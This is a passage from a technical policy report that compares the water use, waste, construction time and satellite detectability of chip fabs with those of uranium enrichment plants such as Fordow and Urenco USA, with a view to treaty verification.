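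The small fab would use about seven times as much water as a plant designed to fuel about 27 large reactors. When the enrichment plant applied for its licence, the small town of Eunice was using 5,600 cubic metres of water a day. The plant would have added about 4% to that, and the small fab without recycling about 30%. The first Arizona fab's total use is greater than the capacity of Eunice's water system, which was 16,350 cubic metres a day.

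The NRC assumed that the enrichment plant's 210 employees would each use 95 litres of water a day, or 20 cubic metres in total. The cooling towers also use city water, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *URENCO USA DP-1481 Renewal and Modification Summary* (2019). A draft permit from the department (2020) would allow up to 6,550 gallons (25 cubic metres) a day of blowdown and filter-cleaning water to flow to a pond.

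The enrichment plant cannot get rid of most of its heat by evaporating water. The NRC expected the plant to draw about 30 MW of electricity, and evaporating its entire daily supply of 240 cubic metres of water would remove only about 7 MW of heat. The rest must go into the air through equipment that works like a building's air conditioner. A fab could do the same, but it has about four times as much heat to remove and would use more electricity doing so.

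Adding water for staff and cooling gives Habib's plant an estimated 5 to 20 cubic metres a day, depending on whether it uses cooling towers. Fifty workers at 95 litres a day each would use about 5 cubic metres, and evaporating away all the heat from 0.2 to 0.4 MW would take another 7 to 14. Twenty cubic metres a day would supply about two dozen homes in Phoenix. The same method gives Fordow 10 to 50 cubic metres a day, with a hundred workers and up to 1.2 MW. Dividing the New Mexico figure by 600 would give Habib's plant less than half a cubic metre a day, which would not supply its staff.

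### Chemical waste from a fab

A fab's main waste by weight is wastewater. At 65% recycling, the first Arizona fab discharges perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 cubic metres a day, which weighs the same number of tonnes. Nearly all of that is water, so the weight is a poor guide to how much the site has to treat or store. The chemicals that the fab removes from the water and the air matter more.

Hydrofluoric acid is the most awkward chemical to handle in a fab's wastewater. Fabs use it to dissolve silicon dioxide, a common insulating film, and the rinse water then carries fluoride. Treatment plants usually add a calcium compound, which turns the fluoride into solid calcium fluoride. Each kilogram of fluoride becomes about two kilograms of solid, and the pressed sludge can still be half water, so the sludge trucked away may weigh four times as much as the original fluoride.

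Ammonia enters the wastewater from cleaning mixtures. A common treatment drives it out of the water as a gas and absorbs it in sulfuric acid, which produces about four kilograms of ammonium sulfate for each kilogram of ammonia. The fab can sell the sulfate as a fertiliser ingredient if it finds a buyer.

Waste solvents come mainly from coating wafers with the light-sensitive chemical and stripping it off afterwards. They are flammable, so fabs keep them out of the water system and send them by tanker for recovery or incineration. Fabs also collect concentrated sulfuric acid separately, because other industries can use it. Polishing leaves a fine grit, often mixed with copper.

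Exhaust gases need separate equipment. Small units near the production machines burn or wash the most dangerous gases, and large scrubbers, usually on or near the roof, clean the rest. A wet scrubber moves pollutants from air to water without destroying them, so it adds to the load on the wastewater plant.

The yearly tonnage is the weakest estimate in this comparison. TSMC has not published waste figures for Arizona, though according to its page *TSMC Arizona* the site will appear in future sustainability reports. The estimate here assumes that a leading-edge wafer leaves 100 kilograms of spent chemicals, sludge and other process waste, with a range of 50 to 200. This is a rough engineering value, not a measurement. The first Arizona fab would then produce

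240,000 wafers a year × 100 kg = 24,000 tonnes a year,

or 12,000 to 48,000 across the range. At 20 tonnes a load, that is about three or four lorries a day.

The small fab would produce about 1,200 tonnes of waste a year. Its waste per wafer, like its electricity use per wafer, is probably higher than this estimate implies, because chemical baths degrade over time even when few wafers pass through them. The fab would also need all the treatment systems described above, though with smaller tanks.

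Sunlit Chemical, a Taiwanese company, planned a plant near TSMC's site to make hydrofluoric acid for chipmaking. The plant's size gives some sense of the quantities involved. The Reynolds Center puts it at 900,000 square feet (84,000 square metres), larger than the first fab's cleanroom, although the plant would presumably serve other customers too.

### Depleted uranium and little else

The NRC expected the New Mexico plant to take in 8,600 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride a year at full production. About 800 tonnes would leave as enriched product, and 7,800 tonnes would remain as depleted uranium hexafluoride.

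The plant would fill 627 steel cylinders a year with depleted material. Each is 3.8 metres long and 1.2 metres across and holds up to 12.5 tonnes. The cylinders would sit on a 9.2-hectare concrete pad with room for 15,727, the most the plant could fill in its lifetime. That many full cylinders would hold nearly 200,000 tonnes.

Moving the depleted uranium hexafluoride off site has been slow. The US government has plants in Ohio and Kentucky that convert it into a more stable form. In 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered letting Urenco USA use another kind of conversion plant, although none yet existed in the United States, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025). The company stores the cylinders on site until it ships them.

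Operating experience suggests the forecast was too high. By the end of 2012, the plant had done 1.53 million SWU and filled 179 cylinders with depleted uranium, according to Urenco USA's *Response to Request for Additional Information*. At the forecast rate, it would have filled about 320. The operator probably extracted more uranium-235 from each tonne of feed than the forecast assumed, which takes more separative work and leaves less waste.

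Those figures give a range of about 1.5 to 2.6 kilograms of depleted uranium hexafluoride per SWU. The formula for separative work gives values in the same range for both small plants. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, Habib's plant would leave about 8 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride a year, or two-thirds of a cylinder. Fordow would leave 2 to 3 tonnes a year and take four years or more to fill a cylinder.

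A plant built for one bomb a year would therefore have almost none of the rows of cylinders that make a commercial enrichment site distinctive. After ten years, Habib's plant would have about seven cylinders of waste, which would take up about 40 square metres at the density of the New Mexico pad.

Other waste is small even at commercial scale. The NRC listed about 1.9 tonnes a year of hazardous and mixed waste, such as solvents and paint cans, for the New Mexico plant. Urenco USA projected about 31 tonnes a year of used ventilation filters at 3 million SWU, but had 57 kilograms after almost two years, partly because a building that would produce many of them had not fully opened. The plant was expected to release less than a kilogram of hydrogen fluoride and less than 10 grams of uranium into the air each year.

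The plant needs equipment to keep those numbers low, including ventilation filters, a treatment system for contaminated liquid, and a workshop for cleaning used machinery. The original design sent about 2,130 cubic metres of treated liquid a year to a lined basin to evaporate. The company later dropped the basin and sent some of that liquid to Eunice's sewage works. The site has to handle far more rainwater. Louisiana Energy Services calculated that about 33,000 cubic metres a year would run off the cylinder pad, and planned a basin of 77,700 cubic metres to catch storm water there.

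### Water and waste compared

| Plant | Fresh water a day | Waste a year, excluding wastewater | Main installations for water and waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-centrifuge plant | 5–20 m³ | About 8 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride | Storage for a few cylinders, air filters, small liquid-treatment system |
| Fordow | 10–50 m³ | 2–3 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride | The same |
| New Mexico plant, for scale | 160–240 m³ | 7,800 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride (forecast) | 9.2-hectare cylinder pad, rainwater basins, air filters, liquid treatment |
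| Small leading-edge fab | 800–1,700 m³ | 1,200 tonnes, range 600–2,400 | Ultrapure water plant, several wastewater lines, solvent storage, scrubbers, cooling towers |
| First TSMC Arizona fab | 6,300–8,300 m³ | 24,000 tonnes, range 12,000–48,000 | The same at larger scale, plus a 6-hectare reclamation plant shared with another fab |

Even using the ends of the ranges that favour the small fab, it takes in 40 times as much water as the 1,000-centrifuge plant and produces about 75 times as much waste. Scale matters less here than it did for floor area. The New Mexico plant has hundreds of times the capacity of either small enrichment plant, yet uses less water than the small fab.

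A big enrichment plant comes close to a big fab only in waste tonnage, and the two differ in where the waste goes. A fab must keep shipping its waste out because it has no room to store thousands of tonnes of acid, solvent and sludge. After ten years, the first Arizona fab might have shipped out 240,000 tonnes and have almost none of it on site, while an enrichment plant of 3 million SWU could have up to 78,000 tonnes on its pad.

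## Estimating construction time

Builders need workers, cranes and materials that leave the site when the work ends, so a plant's footprint is different while it is going up. Published construction times are hard to compare because writers start and stop the clock at different events. Five events apply to both kinds of plant:

- Start of work: builders break ground or begin the tunnel.
- Shell complete: the building has its walls and roof, or the tunnel has reached its full size.
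- Equipment going in: production machines start to arrive, sometimes before the shell is complete.
- First output: the plant makes its first chips or enriched uranium.
- Full output: the plant reaches the capacity its owner planned.

Fab builders also celebrate "topping out", when they place the last structural beam. News reports sometimes treat this as the end of construction, although the walls and nearly all the machines have yet to be installed.

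### When Fordow began

Iran declared Fordow in September 2009 and began enriching uranium there in December 2011. Accounts of when construction started differ by more than five years.

Iran told the IAEA that its atomic energy organisation received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and began building the plant then. The agency replied that commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, found no activity in an image from 10 June 2006 but building materials near the tunnel entrances a year later. If he and the IAEA are both right, work resumed in the second half of 2006, at least six months before the date Iran gave.

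The archive that Israel seized points to 2002. Albright and colleagues describe a planning table that allowed 30 months for the plant, from September 2001 to March 2004. The table dates from the first half of 2002, when the planners had expected the plant to be 10% finished but recorded 0%. Albright and colleagues call the schedule far too ambitious and say that the American invasion of Iraq and the inspections that began in Iran in 2003 disrupted it.

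Counting to December 2011, Fordow took nine to ten years to build if work started in 2002, about five if it started in 2006, and a little over four by Iran's account. Which figure is relevant depends partly on whether Iran reused a military tunnel. *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* (Crail, 2009) reports that Iranian officials argued that it had, saying they had changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit the space, which would have been unnecessary in a tunnel dug for enrichment. The archive's early floor plans are evidence against this argument.

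But tunnel reuse matters even if Iran's account is false. A state with a spare tunnel could skip the first stage of digging, and Brannan notes that Iran had many tunnels on military bases. A state without one would need about two more years, the length of the 2002–2004 work. Neither would need to repeat the two-year lull that followed. A new plant like Fordow might therefore take about five years with an existing tunnel and seven without.

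Even those figures may be too high, because the discovery of the plant disrupted the work. In October 2009, IAEA inspectors found pipes, cables and centrifuge mountings in place but not connected, and a utilities building with transformers and water chillers. Iranian workers were also stripping the pipes out of one of the two halls. According to Albright and colleagues, the United States and its allies had expected the plant to operate in 2010, which would have been about four years after work resumed.

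The time needed to install centrifuges probably did not cause the delay at Fordow. Iran began enrichment at Natanz in February 2007 and had installed 8,692 centrifuges there by November 2009, or roughly 260 a month. At that rate, it could have filled Fordow in a year. By early 2014, more than two years after Fordow started operating, Iran had installed about 2,700 centrifuges there, but only 696 were enriching uranium.

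Installing the machines in Habib's 1,000-centrifuge plant would take about four months at the Natanz rate. An ordinary building of 500 to 1,100 square metres takes perhaps six to twelve months to put up, and connecting and testing the equipment would take some months more. A reasonable estimate for a state that already has the centrifuges is one to two years in total, but the work could easily take longer. The archive's schedule allowed a year for a separate pilot plant, which was only 4% finished around its planned completion date.

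### The first Arizona fab

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Completes Construction of 5nm Fab 21 in Arizona* dates the start of construction to March 2021, while Evertiq's *TSMC's making progress in Arizona fab* (2022) dates the groundbreaking to June 2021. The start date is therefore uncertain by three months, even though this is one of the most publicised factories in the world.

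The fab topped out in July 2022. According to *TSMC Arizona*, TSMC held an opening ceremony that December, at about the time the first production machines arrived. The fab began making engineering wafers, which a company uses to tune its process, in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* dates production at the site from 2024, and the encyclopaedia article dates it from early 2025, so volume production began around the end of 2024.

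| Milestone | Fordow | First TSMC Arizona fab | TSMC Kumamoto, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | 2002, and again in 2006 | March or June 2021 | April 2022 |
| Shell complete | Nearly, by October 2009 | Some months after topping out in July 2022 | December 2023 |
| Equipment going in | By October 2009 (pipes and cables) | About December 2022 | About December 2023 |
| First output | December 2011 | April 2024 (engineering wafers), about December 2024 (volume) | December 2024 (volume) |
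| Full output | Not reached by early 2014 | Still increasing in July 2026 | No figure |

### Faster fabs

The Kumamoto fab is the usual example of quick construction. TSMC began building it only six months after announcing it, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's 'Three' Speed Battle Secrets*. Builders worked around the clock and finished the outer walls by December 2023 (Taipei Times, 2024), and mass production began a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024). However, Kumamoto makes chips with 12- to 28-nanometre processes, well behind the leading edge.

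TSMC's fab in Nanjing, China, took less time. The company broke ground in July 2016, according to the Taipei Times (2017), and shipped its first wafers in the spring of 2018. SemiMedia's *TSMC Nanjing plant announces mass production* (2018) gives the fab's capacity as 20,000 wafers a month, the same as the original plan for Arizona. The Nanjing fab used a process that was no longer TSMC's newest.

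Taiwan's newest fabs make a fairer comparison with Arizona. According to SemiWiki, TSMC began building two fabs for 2-nanometre chips in October 2022, then started installing tools in one in March 2024 and in the other that November. TrendForce's *TSMC May Fast-Track 1.4nm at Central Taiwan Science Park* (2025) reports that 2-nanometre mass production began in the last quarter of 2025.

Rapidus's fab is the closest real example of the small reference fab. Its contractor, Kajima, which also built the Kumamoto fab, started work in September 2023, and the EUV machine arrived 15 months later. *Japan's chip companies are fighting with ski resorts for construction workers* (Mochizuki and Furukawa, 2024) reports that Kajima needed to finish only about half the facility before toolmakers could start installing equipment.

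| Fab | Months from start of work to first tools | Months from first tools to volume production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Nanjing | No figure | No figure | About 21 |
| TSMC Kumamoto | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre fabs in Taiwan | 17 and 25 | 11–21 | 36–38 |
| First TSMC Arizona fab | 18–21 | 24 | 42–45 |
| Rapidus | 15 | 34–39 (planned) | 49–54 (planned) |

TSMC got its first tools into its Arizona fab about as fast as in Kumamoto, despite Arizona's reputation for slow construction. Fitting out the fab and starting up the process then took longer in Arizona, partly because the process there is more advanced and has more steps. Rapidus was the fastest to reach its first tools and plans to take the longest after that, which is unsurprising for a company making its first chips.

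### Construction times by country

The best systematic data come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), which uses an industry database to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, or a little over 22 months.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
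| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The thirty-year regional averages for construction time differ by less than seven months, but the United States average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan averaged 642 days in the 2010s, and China averaged 675.

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte gives a wider gap than VerWey. Semiconductor Digest reports his estimates as about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. His estimates include permits and design, while VerWey's start with construction, so some of the American delay probably comes before construction begins.

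VerWey blames American permits for much of the slowness. Full federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, and air-quality permits can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. But the database leaves out the time before construction, so it cannot show whether permits explain the rise to 918 days. Permits could also slow the work after construction starts. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, complained that every step requires a permit in the United States, according to the South China Morning Post.

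Labour and experience probably explain more of the spread once construction has begun. Kajima could run night and weekend shifts at Kumamoto, and the Taipei Times reports daily pay of 50,000 yen for jobs that normally paid 30,000. In Arizona, TSMC clashed with labour unions. Blaschitz said Taiwanese builders do the same job every day, so they work from drawings that leave out half of what a Western contractor would need.

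Fab size explains little of the variation in construction time. In VerWey's data, the 56 or so East and Southeast Asian fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month took an average of 655 to 731 days to build, depending on the region, about as long as fabs in general. Large projects get more workers, so they don't necessarily take longer. This suggests the small fab would not be much quicker to build than a commercial one.

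A government building a secret fab could ignore its own permit requirements and run three shifts, but it might not have the contractors. VerWey notes that foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of the advanced fabs that were built quickly in China. Power and water can also delay the start of construction. Asia Business Daily reports that the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix announced a fab site in 2019 and had not begun construction five years later, partly because of power and water. South Korea's average of 620 days doesn't include such waits.

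### Workers and materials

TSMC has put its Arizona construction workforce at nearly 10,000 people a day, across more than one fab. The Daily Tribune reported that the governor of Kumamoto said 6,000 to 7,000 people worked daily at the site there, and that it felt as if all the cranes in Japan were at the site. A reader's comment below Pires's article *TSMC's Arizona Fab Construction Emerges at Breakneck Speed* cites a local newspaper for 38 cranes in Arizona in June 2022. The comment is weak evidence, but the number is plausible. For the smaller Rapidus site, Kajima planned to hire up to 4,500 workers.

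Blaschitz's figures for a large modern fab provide a check on these numbers. Such a fab has 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or 15,000 to 20,000 worker-years at 2,000 hours per worker per year. The project would need an average of 9,000 to 12,000 people to finish in 20 months, or 4,700 to 6,300 to finish in 38 months.

The same fab contains 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 785,000 cubic yards (600,000 cubic metres) of concrete. At 8 cubic metres per mixer lorry, the concrete would take 75,000 loads, or about 200 a day for a year. If concrete and labour scale with cleanroom area, the small fab would need about 105,000 cubic metres of concrete and an average of 1,600 to 2,100 workers over 20 months. Rapidus's 4,500 workers are a better upper limit, although its building is designed for a much larger output.

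Fordow's main bulk material was rock. Digging out the planned hall's 16,000 cubic metres would have filled about 2,100 lorries at 20 tonnes each. Access tunnels perhaps tripled the volume, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the volume of concrete in Blaschitz's fab and about half of that in the small fab. Iran has not published the size of Fordow's workforce, but a few hundred is a reasonable guess because limited space at the end of a tunnel restricts how many people can work there. Habib's plant would need only 250 to 550 cubic metres of concrete for a floor half a metre thick.

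Fabs also receive far more equipment than enrichment plants. One EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 lorries and three cargo planes, according to VerWey, so the Arizona fab's four to nine machines would need 80 to 180 lorry loads. If every other tool took two lorries, the Arizona fab's 1,200 tools would add about 2,400 loads, and the small fab's 200 tools would add about 400. At 50 centrifuges to a lorry, Fordow's 3,000 would need about 60 loads and Habib's 1,000 about 20.

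### Outdoor and indoor months

A fab goes through its outdoor stage once, in about 15 to 25 months, and then the work moves inside. The two stages overlap because tools can go into one half of a building while cranes are still working on the other. At the Rapidus site in Hokkaido, Kajima put heated tents over much of the 5.3 hectares so that concrete could set through the winter.

The end of outdoor work is a poor guide to when a fab will start production. TSMC topped out its second Arizona fab in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024). In January 2026 the building was complete but had no production tools, and TSMC planned to start volume production in the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Construction at the site has not paused, because TSMC started building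 a third fab in April 2025.

Outdoor work at Fordow lasted about five years over two periods, much longer than at any of these fabs. Tunnelling is slow, and Iran stopped work partway through. After October 2009, most of the remaining work was underground.

| Plant | Outdoor work | Mostly indoor work before first output | Peak workforce | Concrete poured or rock removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-centrifuge plant | 6–12 months (estimated) | 6–12 months (estimated) | Under 100 (guess) | 250–550 m³ of concrete |
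| Fordow | About 5 years, in two periods | About 2 years | A few hundred (guess) | 16,000–50,000 m³ of rock |
| Small leading-edge fab | 15–20 months (estimated) | 6–12 months (estimated) | 1,600–4,500 | 105,000 m³ of concrete |
| First TSMC Arizona fab | 18–21 months | 16 months to engineering wafers, 24 to volume production | Up to 10,000, shared with other fabs | 600,000–870,000 m³ of concrete |

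After 6 to 12 months of indoor work, the small fab would produce only test wafers. Rapidus started its pilot line four months after its EUV machine arrived but allowed nearly three years to reach volume production. A state new to the process would probably need at least as long, and its outdoor work would already be finished.

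## Judging what satellites would show

Outdoor work took about five years at Fordow and takes about two at a fab, so a satellite could photograph either site many times during construction. Someone would still have to notice the site, identify it and judge whether it is running, and an image that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

Analysts use three kinds of image. Optical images are photographs taken in sunlight. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Thermal images record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which depends on their temperature.

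The sharpness of an image depends on how much ground each pixel covers. When *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) was published, the first commercial satellites with one-metre pixels were just entering service. The best commercial optical images now have pixels of about 30 centimetres. Thermal images are much coarser because thermal wavelengths are about 20 times longer than visible ones, so a thermal telescope at the same height would need an opening about 20 times as wide to record equally fine detail.

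### Noticing a site

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days with ten-metre pixels, and the images are free. At that resolution, the small fab's 1.7 hectares would fill about 170 pixels, and a large fab's 15 hectares about 1,500. Software that compares one month's image with the next would detect the ground-clearing for either fab. The 1,000-centrifuge plant would fill between 5 and 11 pixels. Software could flag that too, but it would also flag new farm sheds and petrol stations across the country.

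Habib concluded that a centrifuge enrichment plant would be very hard to find by satellite. Analysts can estimate the scale of enrichment at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment site, from the production areas visible in metre-resolution images, but only because they already know where the site is.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp, who co-wrote the 2008 centrifuge paper with Wood and Glaser, argued that a centrifuge plant large enough for a weapons programme is small and undemanding enough to pass for an ordinary building. He also argued that many states could make simple centrifuges without the imports that export controls are supposed to catch. If he is right, neither a plant's appearance nor its builders' purchases would give much warning.

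Outsiders did find Natanz and Fordow, but those discoveries don't show how many other plants they missed. North Korea is a worrying example. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in an existing building at Yongbyon, one of the most photographed nuclear sites in the world.

Satellite image archives also held pictures of Iran's two plants before the public knew what they were. Natanz was easy to see once someone had pointed to it, because Iran dug its huge halls as open pits and covered them later. But, as Habib notes, it took an opposition group to identify the location in 2002. After the American strike in June 2025, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, laid a recent image over one from the years when the pits were still open, and found that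 the bomb hole was directly above the hall that held the centrifuges.

The gap was longer at Fordow, where the first commercial images of construction predate Iran's declaration by seven years. Western governments said in 2009 that they had been watching the site for some time, so the images were useful to agencies with a reason to look there. To anyone else, they showed some digging at the foot of a mountain in a country with many military tunnels.

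Analysts now search Iran much more closely, and the delay seems to be shorter. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes a tunnel site near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both the Isfahan nuclear complex and Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site beside Natanz. Images showed building work at the Behjatabad site in December 2025 and a new road a month later. The Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to it in November 2026, when Iran had begun to fence it. The institute expects the site to cover about 50 square kilometres but doesn't know what it is for. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that it could be a missile base, because the entrances resemble those at other Iranian bases.

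Inspectors can also know that a plant exists without knowing where it is. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 that it had a new enrichment plant, but five months later the agency still did not know its precise location. Albright and his co-authors think it was to be inside the tunnels at Isfahan, but this is an inference that no picture of the mountain could confirm or rule out.

Habib also examined whether a small plant could be detected by its radio emissions. Centrifuge motors run on alternating current, so they produce a changing magnetic field. Habib tested a simple model of this field on a computer fan. The model predicted that the field would fall with the cube of distance, and the measured exponent was 2.9. Habib then applied the model to 1,000 centrifuges. Lightning around the world produces constant background noise at the same frequencies. Above that noise, a receiver could detect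 the plant from 0.5 to 3 kilometres away under the assumptions most favourable to detection, and from a few hundred metres at most under others.

A receiver could not detect a bigger plant from much farther away. The motors are out of step with each other, so ten times as many produce only √10, or about 3.2, times the field. The field falls with the cube of distance, so the range grows by a factor of about 1.5, the cube root of 3.2. Habib's best-case range rises from 2.1 kilometres for 1,000 machines to 3.1 for 10,000. A receiver with a 3-kilometre range would have to visit about 58,000 places to search a country the size of Iran, so the method could help to check a suspected building but not to find one.

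### Telling what the site is

A fab has more outdoor equipment than an enrichment plant, and most of it is recognisable from above.

| Mark | First Arizona fab | Small fab | Other places that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large flat roof | 6 to 8 hectares | 0.7 to 1 hectare | Warehouses, most factories |
| Cooling towers | Enough for about 119 MW of heat | Enough for about 14 MW | Data centres, power stations, chemical works |
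| Gas yard, with tanks and tall air-separation columns | Two gas companies' plants | A few tanks, perhaps one column | Steelworks, display factories |
| Substation | Up to about 200 MW | Up to about 24 MW | Any large electricity user |
| Water treatment, with tanks and basins | About 3 hectares | A small group of tanks | Display factories, food and chemical plants |
| Exhaust stacks and scrubbers | Many | Some | Chemical and drug factories |

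None of these features is unique to fabs, but few other plants have all of them in the same proportions. An analyst who saw a six-hectare windowless building with its own gas plant, chemical tanks and water works could be fairly confident that it contained a large cleanroom. But the small fab, on 1.7 hectares with cooling and power equipment for 14 MW, could be mistaken for a drug factory or a university research centre unless the analyst had another reason to be suspicious.

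Fordow looked nothing like this. The useful signs on the surface were its tunnel entrances, support building, wide security perimeter and the ventilation shafts that came up through the mountain. Iran had reinforced the shafts before the American attack, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, and the United States aimed its bombs at them. These features showed that Iran had something valuable underground, but a missile base or a command bunker would also need doors, air and a fence. Identifying Fordow as an enrichment plant required the information that came with the pictures.

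A fab is most easily confused with other plants that need clean air and a lot of power. Data centres are the most common of these, and a large one can draw as much electricity as the Arizona fab. From above, a data centre differs mainly in having no gas yard or chemical tanks, and little water treatment beyond that for its cooling. It also usually has backup generators for its whole load, which at 100 MW means several dozen in rows, while a fab tends to back up only its critical systems.

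Battery plants have large buildings and dry rooms, where the air must contain almost no moisture. An analyst could mistake the equipment that recovers solvent from electrode coating for a fab's exhaust treatment. But battery plants need little ultrapure water and far less nitrogen than a fab, so their gas and water yards are smaller than those of a fab with a similar roof area.

Display factories are the hardest to rule out. They deposit, pattern and etch thin films on glass much as a fab does on silicon, and they need the same cleanrooms, gases and rinse water. The largest display factories handle sheets of glass about three metres across, so their buildings are often bigger than a fab's, but a smaller display factory might be indistinguishable from a fab until someone learned what went in and out.

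Satellite images could not distinguish a leading-edge fab from an older fab or a memory-chip fab, because they cannot show which patterning machines are inside. A treaty on AI chips would depend on that information.

Analysts of China's chip industry regularly run into this limit. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite pictures of three big new sites in Guanlan, in Shenzhen, built since 2022 in the same distinctive style. People familiar with the projects told the newspaper that Huawei ran one of them to make phone processors and its Ascend AI chips. They linked the others to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, and SwaySure, a memory-chip company. The pictures were good evidence of the speed of construction and the shared design, but the newspaper relied on its sources to learn what each building was for and how Huawei was connected to it.

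Bloomberg had reported in August 2023 that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby group, believed Huawei had bought at least two existing plants and was building at least three more, under other companies' names. Satellite images would show no new building where Huawei had bought an existing plant.

Images can still reveal things that companies would rather not disclose. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed to an enclosed bridge between two buildings that American export rules treated differently, both owned by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. If wafers could cross the bridge, the two buildings were in practice one fab. But the bridge would have meant little if SemiAnalysis had not already known who owned the buildings and how the rules treated each.

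These fabs were mostly commercial plants in industrial districts, and their owners had to hire staff, win subsidies and buy foreign tools. The owners kept their customers and processes secret but seldom hid the buildings. The fabs are therefore weak evidence of how a fab would look if a state tried to hide everything about it, though they do suggest that finding the building in satellite images would be easier than identifying its process and customer.

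### Bernstein's test at Portsmouth

If a treaty banned the production of uranium for weapons, inspectors might want to check from a distance that gaseous diffusion plants had closed. Heat is the natural sign to look for, and Bernstein tested how well a satellite could measure it. He chose an easy target, the gaseous diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Its three process buildings had roofs of 11.4 to 13 hectares each, and its compressors turned enormous amounts of electricity into heat.

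The images came from Landsat-5, an American satellite whose thermal pixels were 120 metres on a side, so each building covered only eight or nine of them. Bernstein found about 200 archived images from 1988 to 1998 and kept about 50 after discarding the cloudy and faulty ones. He analysed two of these. The first was taken on 16 February 1991, when the plant was making highly enriched uranium. The second was taken on 12 March 1994, when it was making reactor fuel and the operators had shut down 85% to 90% of the stages in building 326.

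First he worked out how warm the roofs should be. Heat flows up through the roof from the hot air under the ceiling, and the roof sheds it to the air above by convection and radiation. When the two flows balance,

(K / Δx)(T_int − T_roof) = C(T_roof − T_air) + εσ(T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴),

where K is the conductivity of the roof, Δx its thickness, C a coefficient for convection in still air, ε the emissivity (how efficiently the surface radiates) and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The temperatures in the radiation term are in kelvin. With a ceiling at 60 °C and outside air at 4 °C, the roof settles at about 18 °C, or 14 °C above the air. On a 35 °C day the difference shrinks to 6 °C. Bernstein expected a typical rise of 10 to 15 °C, easily more than the few degrees that his images could resolve.

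With his values, the equation makes the roof warmer than the outside air by about a quarter of the temperature difference between the ceiling and the outside air. A roof 14 °C warmer than the air would lose about 210 watts per square metre, or about 76 MW over all three buildings. At the capacity that Zhang and von Hippel list for Portsmouth, the plant would have used about 2,270 MW, so roughly 97% of the heat left some other way, mostly through the cooling towers.

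Then came the measurements.

| | February 1991 | March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature of the whole scene | −7.7 °C | 4.4 °C |
| Roof temperatures | 3.4 to 4.1 °C | 22.1 to 26.1 °C |
| Rise above the scene | 11 to 12 °C | 18 to 22 °C |
| Wind | Breeze | Calm |

The plant stood out clearly on both days. It looked much hotter in 1994, when one of its buildings was nearly idle, than in 1991. Wind and sun explain the difference. Bernstein calculated that a steady wind of 6.7 metres per second could cool the roofs by about 15 °C, while sunshine could add 10 to 15 °C. An analyst who compared the two images directly would have concluded that activity had risen.

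Comparing buildings within the same image removes some of this error, since they share the weather. In 1994 the idle building was 4 °C cooler than the busiest one, compared with 0.6 °C in 1991. That fits the shutdown, but about 2 °C of the difference could have come from how the supplier smoothed the image. Bernstein therefore did not claim to be able to detect a change inside one building. He also had no image of Portsmouth switched off. The sun warms empty buildings too, so he suggested using images taken at night or in the early morning.

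He concluded that thermal images could show that a diffusion plant was operating and could help in deciding when to send inspectors, but were not sufficient on their own. About five usable images a year were available at Portsmouth, and he thought that was enough because restarting part of such a plant takes months.

A later case supports him. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (2015), Catherine Dill used free Landsat 8 images, which have 100-metre thermal pixels, to examine a secretive Chinese diffusion plant whose status outsiders disputed. Its two long halls were warmer than their surroundings. Dill took this, local press reports and the absence of any sign that China had converted the plant to centrifuges as evidence that it was still running. However, she did not yet have a temperature, and a warm roof in daylight is ambiguous in the way Bernstein described.

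### Heat from the four plants

Bernstein ruled out monitoring centrifuge plants with thermal satellite images because they use much less energy than diffusion plants and have only about a tenth of the roof area for the same capacity. The roof would cover no more than one Landsat-5 pixel, or about four on Landsat-7, whose thermal pixels were 60 metres wide. He took ten pixels as a rough minimum for telling whether a plant was operating, which would require pixels about 30 metres wide.

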